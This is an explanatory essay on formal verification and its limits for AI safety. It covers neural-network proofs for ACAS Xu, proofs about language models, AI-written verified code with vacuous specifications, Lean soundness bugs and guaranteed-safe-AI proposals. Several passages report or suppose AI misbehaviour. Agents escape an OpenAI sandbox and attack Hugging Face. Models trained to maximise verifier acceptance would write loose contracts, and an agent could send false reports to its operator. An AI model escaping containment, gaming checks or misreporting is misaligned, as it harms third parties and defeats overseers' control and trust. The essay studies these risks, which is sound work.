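| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |

The researchers later decided that the 35 failures were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the rule was stricter than necessary. The failure in the last row was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The plan was to retrain the network.

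### Local robustness and interval bounds

Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness, a property that can be defined without knowledge of aviation. A network is locally robust at an input, within a distance ε, if changing each input number by at most ε never changes the network's decision. At one of five test points, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of up to 0.025 does. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1. Local robustness is also a proxy, because a network that gives the same bad advice everywhere around a point is robust there.

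Many verifiers prove robustness by computing bounds on the output. Take a tiny network with the output y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, y is 1. With ε = 0.1, x1 can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic carries these limits through the network step by step:

- The sum x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
- The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
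- Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
- y is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The true range is only 0.8 to 1.2. With both ReLUs on, x1 cancels out and y equals 2 × x2. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it bounds the sum and the difference separately. Its lower bound of 0.6 combines the smallest sum, which requires x1 = 0.9, with the largest difference, which requires x1 = 1.1.

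If the network advises a turn whenever y is above 0.7, it is robust at this point, but interval arithmetic can't prove it. Loose bounds never produce a false proof, but they often fail to prove a property that holds. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes such failures as "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations".

In a deeper network, each layer further inflates the already inflated ranges from the layer before. If every layer doubled the width of the range, as happened here, six layers would make it 64 times too wide. Better methods track how each value depends on the inputs, which in this example gives the exact answer. They also lose precision when a ReLU could be either on or off. With ε = 0.3, for instance, x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and no single linear formula describes the second ReLU. The verifier can split the problem into two cases and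 bound each separately, but every further undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect any exact method to be extremely slow on some networks.

### From single advisories to collisions

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, and proving a rule about single advisories cannot establish that it does. The system gives new advice every second, and as the aircraft turns, the inputs change and the advice may change too. The proofs by Katz and colleagues imply safe flight only if advice that obeys the rules at each moment also keeps the aircraft apart over a whole encounter. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

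Bak and Tran (2022) tested this linking assumption in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the aircraft being steered, whereas most earlier work had analysed the networks alone. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, just outside the system's range. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the steered aircraft follows all advice immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

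Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations and discard the ones in which they would have given different advice.
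4. Repeat until no situations are left, which shows that these collisions can't happen, or until the aircraft are back at their starting distance, which gives a complete path to a collision.

Step 3 would involve infinitely many situations, so Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks. With rounded inputs, the networks behave like a lookup table again, and checking them only requires running them. But rounding also changes the system, so whenever the method found a collision, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and used a finer grid if the aircraft no longer collided.

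The method usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system steered it back into that path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale the network uses, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

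They did prove that the system with rounded inputs is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is less than a fifth of the range of speeds the system was designed for, and the proof doesn't apply to the original networks. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the original networks can cause a collision.

Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. A batch contained an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing, so about 13 in 14 of the latter batches would contain none.

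The system can still make flying safer overall despite these rare collisions. Its developers had judged it by comparing the number of collisions with and without it, and a system can reduce that number while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. No system can protect a slow aircraft from a fast intruder that is trying to hit it. Bak and Tran refuted the claim that the system prevents all collisions under ideal conditions, but not the claim that it reduces their number.

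They could check it because a collision can be defined by the distance between the aircraft, and simple equations describe how the aircraft move. They calculated whether good advice leads to safe flight instead of assuming it, but the calculation rests on new assumptions about sensors, intruders and whether the aircraft follows the advice. Collisions found with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder still reveal a problem, but a system proved safe under those conditions might fail in real traffic. Some researchers want to extend such proofs to the effects of AI systems on the world in general, which would require modeling much more than two aircraft.

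Closed-loop proofs still concern small networks. The benchmark controllers in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include networks with 50 to 300 ReLUs. One property to prove is that four quantities describing a mechanical system stay between −2 and 2 for 20 time steps.

### Larger networks and faulty verifiers

Proofs about single passes through a network have advanced further. For the 41 proofs in the second row of the table above, Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network on average. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the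 AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The largest network in the contest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounted for only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel. Two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had about 70,000 parameters each. The property to prove was that their classification of an image stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255. Some problems came closer to closed-loop safety by building a model of the controlled machine into the network, but those networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

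The networks in one set of problems, safeNLP, classify sentences for chatbots, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence and various rewordings of it into points, each a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then has to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those points. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers. A user's own wording may also fall outside the box.

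Verifiers also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the program in fourth place and 955 from a newcomer with a late bug in its handling of counterexamples. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is detected only if the organisers already know the answer or another program finds a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks with approximate numbers. The organisers eventually want to require each program to produce a proof that others can check.

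### Proofs about language models

For large language models, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that existing guarantees cover wrappers around the model, distributions of prompts, finite tests or recorded actions, but not the worst case of what the network itself computes. Researchers have proved properties of individual parts of the network. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds how much the output of single attention heads (components that combine information from different words) can change in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The bounds are accurate to within 10 per cent of the output's range, but only for relative input changes of up to 0.002. Other proofs build on interpretability, such as those in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) for attention in GPT-2's first layers.

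*BlockCert* (2025) covers models as large as TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It uses a theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean to bound the difference between the model and a copy assembled from extracted parts. The bound relies on errors measured on particular prompts and on an unproved assumption about how much each part can amplify those errors. *BlockCert* states that it gives no guarantee for all inputs.

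Another approach proves something about a model's possible responses to a single prompt, rather than to all prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most likely, and applies a fixed check to each complete one. Suppose that responses with a total probability of 60 per cent have passed the check, responses with a total of 15 per cent have failed, and the rest are unexplored. The probability that the model's response passes must then be between 60 and 85 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tree but computes only a minimum probability of harmful output, so its method can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but cannot show that it is safe.

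Wadhwa and colleagues applied their method to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt risky if the model's response had a more than 10 per cent chance of failing the check. In the test for toxic language, they proved that 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe. For Qwen3-4B, they proved that 54 were risky and 142 were safe, but could not decide the rest. Each proof took about two minutes, but the responses were at most 32 tokens long (roughly two dozen words), and the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length.

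These proofs are about models of a size that people use, and they come closer than any of the other work to a statement about harm. But what they prove depends on how harm is checked. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so they define toxic language as whatever an existing classifier flags. For privacy, a response fails only if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from a published collection of company emails, so a response that disclosed someone's medical history would pass.

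## Programs and theorems checked by machine

People can prove much more about ordinary programs than about neural networks, partly because they can write a program with its proof in mind. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library in this way. Verification takes far more work than programming alone, so most software has no proof. AI models are reducing this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

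In those tests, the specification came with the task. Increasingly, models also write the specification, in which case a valid proof may establish very little.

### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for the language Rust. In both, each function can have a contract. The precondition, which follows the keyword "requires", limits the inputs the function must handle. The postcondition, which follows "ensures", states what must be true of the output.

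Suppose a function takes an integer x and returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise, with the postcondition that the result is at least 0. The verifier looks for an x that breaks the postcondition. Either x and −x would both have to be negative, or x would have to be both at least 0 and below 0. A solver of the kind Agent-C uses finds that neither is possible, so the postcondition holds for every integer.

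Loops are harder to verify because the verifier can't go through every possible number of repetitions. The programmer, or a model, has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. For a loop that searches a list for its largest number, an invariant could be "the current candidate is at least as large as every number examined so far". The verifier checks that this holds before the first pass and that each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, it has examined every number, so the candidate is at least as large as all of them. Without an invariant, the verifier usually rejects even a correct program. When one function calls another, the verifier uses the second function's contract, not its code.

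Lean is a proof assistant in which people write programs, theorems and proofs in the same language. A programmer states a theorem about a program and builds a proof step by step, and a small core called the kernel checks every step. Lean allows the placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing, so Bursuc and colleagues searched the models' answers for this and other ways of bypassing the check.

### A specification for sorting

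Suppose the only postcondition in a sorting program's specification is that the output is in ascending order. Formally, for any two positions i < j in the output, the number at i is at most the number at j. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The verifier will accept the program, and the proof is valid for every possible input.

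Adding clauses rules out more wrong programs. For the input 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3:

| Postcondition | A wrong output it permits |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | The empty list |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order, same length, same values ignoring repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| Ascending order, and a rearrangement of the input | None |

"Rearrangement" means that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. This clause rules out the program that returns an empty list, since the input 1 contains a value that the output lacks. The proof for a genuine sorting program becomes longer, because it must also show that each swap preserves the number of copies of every value. For lists of integers, the two clauses together allow exactly one output per input.

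The clauses are not enough for every use of sorting. If a program sorts customer records by surname, they allow the records of two customers named Smith to appear in either order. Someone who needs the two records to stay in their original order has to add that requirement to the specification.

Writing such clauses is slow even for short problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that experts needed several person-weeks to specify 164 small programming tasks. One task is to sort only the numbers at every third position. Its specification takes three clauses: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions don't change, and the numbers at every third position are in ascending order.

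The researchers then had six models write specifications for the same tasks. A specification counted as a success if a model could prove that it accepted every correct test output and found no proof that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28 per cent. That figure probably understates its ability to write specifications, because even for the experts' specifications, Gemini could prove that they accepted every correct output in only 30 per cent of tasks.

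### Accepted proofs without a postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what a verifier's acceptance shows when a model writes everything. They reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the 1,640 attempts. Of those accepted, 1.9 per cent had a proof tied to a predicate (a named true-or-false condition) or function defined in the specification, 3.4 per cent had a postcondition without such a link, and 94.7 per cent had no postcondition. On two other sets of problems, the shares with such a link were 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

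The researchers found this with a structural test that takes less than a hundredth of a second. A program passes if it has at least one postcondition and at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function from the specification file. The test is part of a scheme that distinguishes three kinds of failure. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, they look like this:

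- **No accepted proof.** The verifier rejects the program, because the program is wrong or the proof has a gap.
- **No link to the specification.** The specification file correctly defines what a maximum is, but the program has no postcondition that uses the definition. The verifier accepts the program without checking that it finds the maximum.
- **A specification that misses the requirement.** The postcondition uses the definition, but the definition only demands a number that is at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the verifier and the structural test.

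A correct program can fail the structural test. A function that doubles a number can have the postcondition "the result equals 2 × x", which is complete but mentions no named predicate, so the function fails. Conversely, a function passes if its postcondition mentions a predicate that is true of everything. Most of the HumanEval programs worked, with 92.6 per cent of all attempts passing the benchmark's ordinary tests and 77.4 per cent passing a more demanding set. Their proofs also had some value, because Dafny had established that the programs terminate and that their operations are well defined.

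Claude may have omitted postconditions simply because the example the original pipeline gives it has none. For this reason, Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results, not the pipeline. The 1.9 per cent figure is evidence that a verifier can accept a program while checking almost nothing about what it computes, but it doesn't show how well Claude writes specifications when asked for them.

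Their own pipeline rejects every component that fails the structural test. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the programs it had fully verified still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests rather than from a bad specification. On the second set, the researchers also checked the contracts of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests, partly by running each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs to see whether it distinguished them. Only 535 of the programs (40.7 per cent) passed these checks.

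### Contracts that leave something out

In a larger study, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five models produced 13,716 files for 762 tasks. Each file contained a program, a contract and a proof. Verus accepted about half of them. The researchers checked 7,081 accepted files for trivial contracts, tested the contracts on sample inputs and outputs, and had Verus try to prove each contract equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3 per cent of these files passed all three checks.

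A contract is trivial if its precondition is always false, since no input counts and any program meets it. It is also trivial if its postcondition is always true, since any output is allowed. Such contracts were rare, at about 1.5 per cent of the accepted files. Contracts that are too weak but not trivial are harder to notice. In one task, a function had to return the shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract required the output to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows the answer [9].

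The checks flagged 53.5 per cent of the accepted files, but not all of these have a defect. In 55 per cent of the flagged cases, the only evidence is that Verus failed to prove two contracts equivalent, which can happen even when they mean the same thing. The remaining flagged files, about 24 per cent of all accepted files, failed a sample case or were proved trivial. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 of the reference contracts and found probable defects in 36. After they added a missing guarantee to one, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to it.

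Acceptance by the verifier is still informative. Verus proved 46.8 per cent of the accepted contracts equivalent to the reference, compared with 14.5 per cent of contracts in files whose proofs had failed. But acceptance is a poor basis for choosing between models. In one pipeline, Verus accepted files from DeepSeek-Reasoner 24 percentage points more often than files from Llama on the same tasks, but there was no clear difference in how often their contracts were right. A developer who trained a model to maximise acceptance would reward loose contracts, because they are easier to prove.

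Experts also write incomplete specifications. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once, and found faults in their specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these faults, in IronFleet, a system written in Dafny that keeps copies of the same data on several machines. IronFleet's program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues made a small change that switched off the detection of repeated requests, and Dafny still accepted the program. If a bank used such a system, a customer whose computer resent a payment after a network fault could pay twice, and the proof would still hold. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten faults in the specifications of six verified Dafny systems, and each fault let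 an incorrect program pass verification.

### Certificates for weak and strong specifications

Silva and colleagues automate what Fonseca and colleagues did to IronFleet by hand. They call a specification weak if two programs that both meet it can give different outputs on the same valid input. They call it strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input. Under these definitions, "the output is in ascending order" is a weak specification for sorting, and adding the rearrangement clause makes it strong for lists of integers.

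To show that a specification is weak, the tool DafnyCert makes small changes to the original program, keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts, and runs them on sample inputs until one gives a different output from the original. That version and the input form a certificate that anyone can recheck. In one benchmark problem, a function computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large, and the only postcondition is that the number is at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original function returns 462.

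DafnyCert uses a proof to certify that a function's contract is strong. It writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the two outputs are equal. Dafny ignores the function's code and uses only its contract, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows only one output for each input. The method works only for functions that don't depend on chance.

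The researchers assembled certificates for 3,910 functions from two benchmarks, 91.3 per cent of them automatically. They certified 85 per cent of the specifications as weak, but this figure does not show how common weak specifications are, because the larger benchmark's specifications came from a language model asked to write one weak and one strong specification per problem. The disagreements with the benchmarks' own labels are more informative. Among the larger benchmark's single-function files, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Human annotators labelled the smaller benchmark more accurately. They got 20 of 218 labels wrong, 19 of them by labelling a weak specification strong.

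A specification can be weak without being faulty. One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to add two binary numbers, written as lists of digits with the least significant digit first. The specification requires the result to be a list of zeros and ones with the right value. It is weak because it allows more than one answer, such as 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 for the number two, but most users wouldn't mind which they got.

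A strong specification can also be wrong. If the postcondition for the ladder problem were "the result equals 0", it would allow exactly one output for every input, and DafnyCert would certify it as strong. Both readings of Lahiri's request to remove duplicates can be strong specifications, so a certificate of strength can't show which one the user meant.

### The boundary of the proof

Even with the right specification, a proof covers only the parts of the software that someone specified, and it depends on the software that runs the program and checks the proof. Both limits appeared in lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but the theorem by itself would also hold for two programs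 that left the data unchanged.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and gave it to a Claude agent with tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to provoke errors. About 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose two faults outside the proofs.

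The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. An archive records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the file's size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the sum came out as 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever was next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Lean proofs about a program assume that the runtime works correctly, so no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out the fault.

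Faults can also affect proof checking. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text. When a program asked for one byte at an enormously high position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. Lean's optional native_decide command lets a proof use compiled code to evaluate an expression. Trail of Bits evaluated the same expression both ways and so proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem.

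The bug was outside the kernel. Using native_decide adds an axiom, an assumption that the compiled code gives the right answer, and Lean lists this axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on. Anyone who checked that list would have seen that the short proof of Fermat's theorem relied on more than Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the last part of the bug within five days. Rechecking proofs with a separate kernel would add protection, especially when an AI system has a reason to look for such bugs.

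### Theorems and the definitions they use

In mathematics, the checkable property and the one that matters are nearly the same. Mathematicians want to know whether a statement is true, and a proof in Lean settles the question, provided the formal statement has the intended meaning. The statement does not have to capture users' wishes or model physical conditions.

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little a person may need to read to check a machine-written proof. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n above 2. Claude wrote the 13-million-line Lean proof in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. A reader needs to check only that line, the definitions it uses (such as those of whole numbers and powers) and the list of axioms. Claude also wrote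 many intermediate definitions, but a mistake in one of them could not make the final theorem false, because Lean's kernel checks every step of the proof.

There is more to read for the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23, 2026. They settled an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many such products, and the permanent has only plus signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the new proofs establish that the permanent has no fast method that uses only additions and multiplications, except in number systems where plus and minus are the same. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking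 wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations for an n-by-n table must grow at least as fast as exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which is faster than any polynomial in n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Anthropic's Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Aaronson considers the Lean proofs stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally demand. To trust the theorem, someone still has to read its statement and the definitions of a permanent, a circuit (a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications), circuit size and polynomial growth, but not all the lines of the proof. If the definition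 of a circuit had left out multiplication, for example, the theorem would be easy and uninteresting, but Lean would still accept it.

In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) also worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or models translating a theorem into it incorrectly. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain search problems must take. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic stated that AI models had compared its printed proof with the Lean version, which is a judgement about meaning and not a mechanical check. When the two versions differ, Lean has confirmed only the formal one, and the rest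 of the announced result depends on the written argument.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and Lean can't check that. When OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, some with Lean proofs, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet.

### Memory safety and isolation

Some properties of software are valuable in themselves and easy to state. One is memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas reserved for it. Attackers exploit violations to steal data or take control of a computer. The rule is the same for a web browser and a compression program, so nobody has to work out a new specification for each program or guess what its users want. Dafny checks that a program stays within the bounds of its lists even if its author has written no postcondition.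 Many languages enforce these bounds by checking each access while the program runs.

The lean-zip results show the value of machine-checked proofs. The Claude agent, which had not been told about the proofs, called lean-zip "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". But a memory-safe program can still be useless or harmful. For example, it could always return an empty list, or email a customer's records to a stranger.

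Isolation means that programs sharing a computer can't read or alter each other's data except through permitted channels. Proving isolation can require comparing two runs, as with noninterference. DafnyCert's proof of strength similarly compares two calls. The specification must list the permitted channels, but an engineer can do that without defining harm.

Isolation could prevent an AI agent from reaching files or networks outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research which work on AI security mattered most. Formal verification of specific security properties, such as the absence of unauthorised outbound data transfers, ranked ninth.

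A proof of isolation assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells to change the contents of neighbouring rows. A proof about the software alone doesn't rule this out. Permitted channels also remain a risk. An agent that may send reports to its operator can send a false one despite the proof.

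## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

A proof of isolation shows which files and networks an AI agent can reach, but not how its actions affect people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to give a quantitative, mathematically backed guarantee that the systems will not cause unacceptable harm.

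They argue that tests can't provide such a guarantee because testers may miss failures that users or attackers find later. An incident in July 2026 fits this argument. OpenAI had agents built on an unreleased model attempt hacking tasks inside a sandbox that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, note that only a proof can rule out every such escape, and that the remaining risk then lies in the proof's assumptions.

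### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

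Suppose a company wants its warehouse robot never to run into anyone. The world model might include the assumptions that people move at up to 2 metres per second, that the robot instantly detects anyone within 2 metres, and that it needs at most half a second and half a metre to stop. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. The verifier can prove that a robot meets this specification if it brakes whenever somebody comes within 2 metres. While the robot is stopping, the person covers at most 1 metre and the robot half a metre, so at least half a metre remains between them. If somebody runs at 5 metres per second, or steps out from behind a shelf right next to the robot, the proof no longer applies, even though its mathematics is still valid.

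This world model allows every path a person could walk within the speed limit, instead of predicting which one they will take, and the proof covers all of them. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. As a result, the robot is too cautious and brakes even for people who are walking away.

Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu had the same three parts, with the aircraft's equations of motion as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to household robots, medical advice and the climate.

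### How doubt about the model limits the guarantee

Let M stand for the assumption that the world model is right, and δ (delta) for the largest risk of harm that the proof allows. The guarantee is then

P(harm | M) ≤ δ,

which means that the probability of harm is at most δ if the model is right. Let ε (epsilon) be the probability that the model is badly wrong. In that case the proof gives no protection, and the risk of harm could be as high as 1. The total risk is therefore bounded by

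P(harm) ≤ (1 − ε) × δ + ε.

Some invented numbers show which term matters:

| Proved risk if the model is right (δ) | Chance that the model is badly wrong (ε) | Bound on the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, making the proof a thousand times stronger barely lowers the bound on total risk, while improving the model lowers it a lot. The bound is pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But if it did so only one time in ten, the total risk would still be about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the proved figure.

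Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a system that acts in n steps. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system will be safe in reality. With ε at 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is 99.0 per cent for 10 steps but 36.8 per cent for 1,000. As one remedy, they suggest verifying a system for a limited period and shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

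Another option is to verify the system against many world models, weighted by plausibility, so that the proved bound reflects some of the uncertainty about which model is right. This helps only if at least one of the models is close to the truth. A runtime monitor can also check whether what happens is possible under the model. The warehouse robot could stop whenever its sensors recorded someone moving faster than 2 metres per second, though it might stop too late to protect the first person who ran.

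### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can interpret (1) | Learned models of cause and effect, which people test (2) or experts fully audit (3) | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world and needs no model (5) |
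| Safety specification (0–7) | None (0), a pool of human judges (1), or plain language that an AI system interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic with neural networks standing for human concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee (0), or various kinds of testing (1–5) | Methods that would cover every case if they ran forever (6–7), or whose coverage is known after a finite time (8) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

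Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The warehouse robot's specification would be at level 3, because it covers only collisions. A developer can also combine levels, for example by pairing a rigorous model of a machine's sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

The framework's grades for the specification extend beyond rules a machine can check without judgement. At level 4, a formal rule could forbid "harm" while a neural network classified what counts as harm. The proof would then establish that the system avoids whatever that network flags, much like the proofs about toxic language that relied on a classifier. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to such proxies for harm.

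### Screening DNA orders

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They wanted software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware to run only software with such a proof. AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs, so most deployed systems would not be neural networks. They called this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence.

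One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and orders its DNA from a laboratory. Proofs would block the attack at several points. AI for biochemical design would refuse to produce anything that was not "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

In 2024, Andrew Dickson objected that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating an entire human body at the molecular level, which is impossible in practice. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

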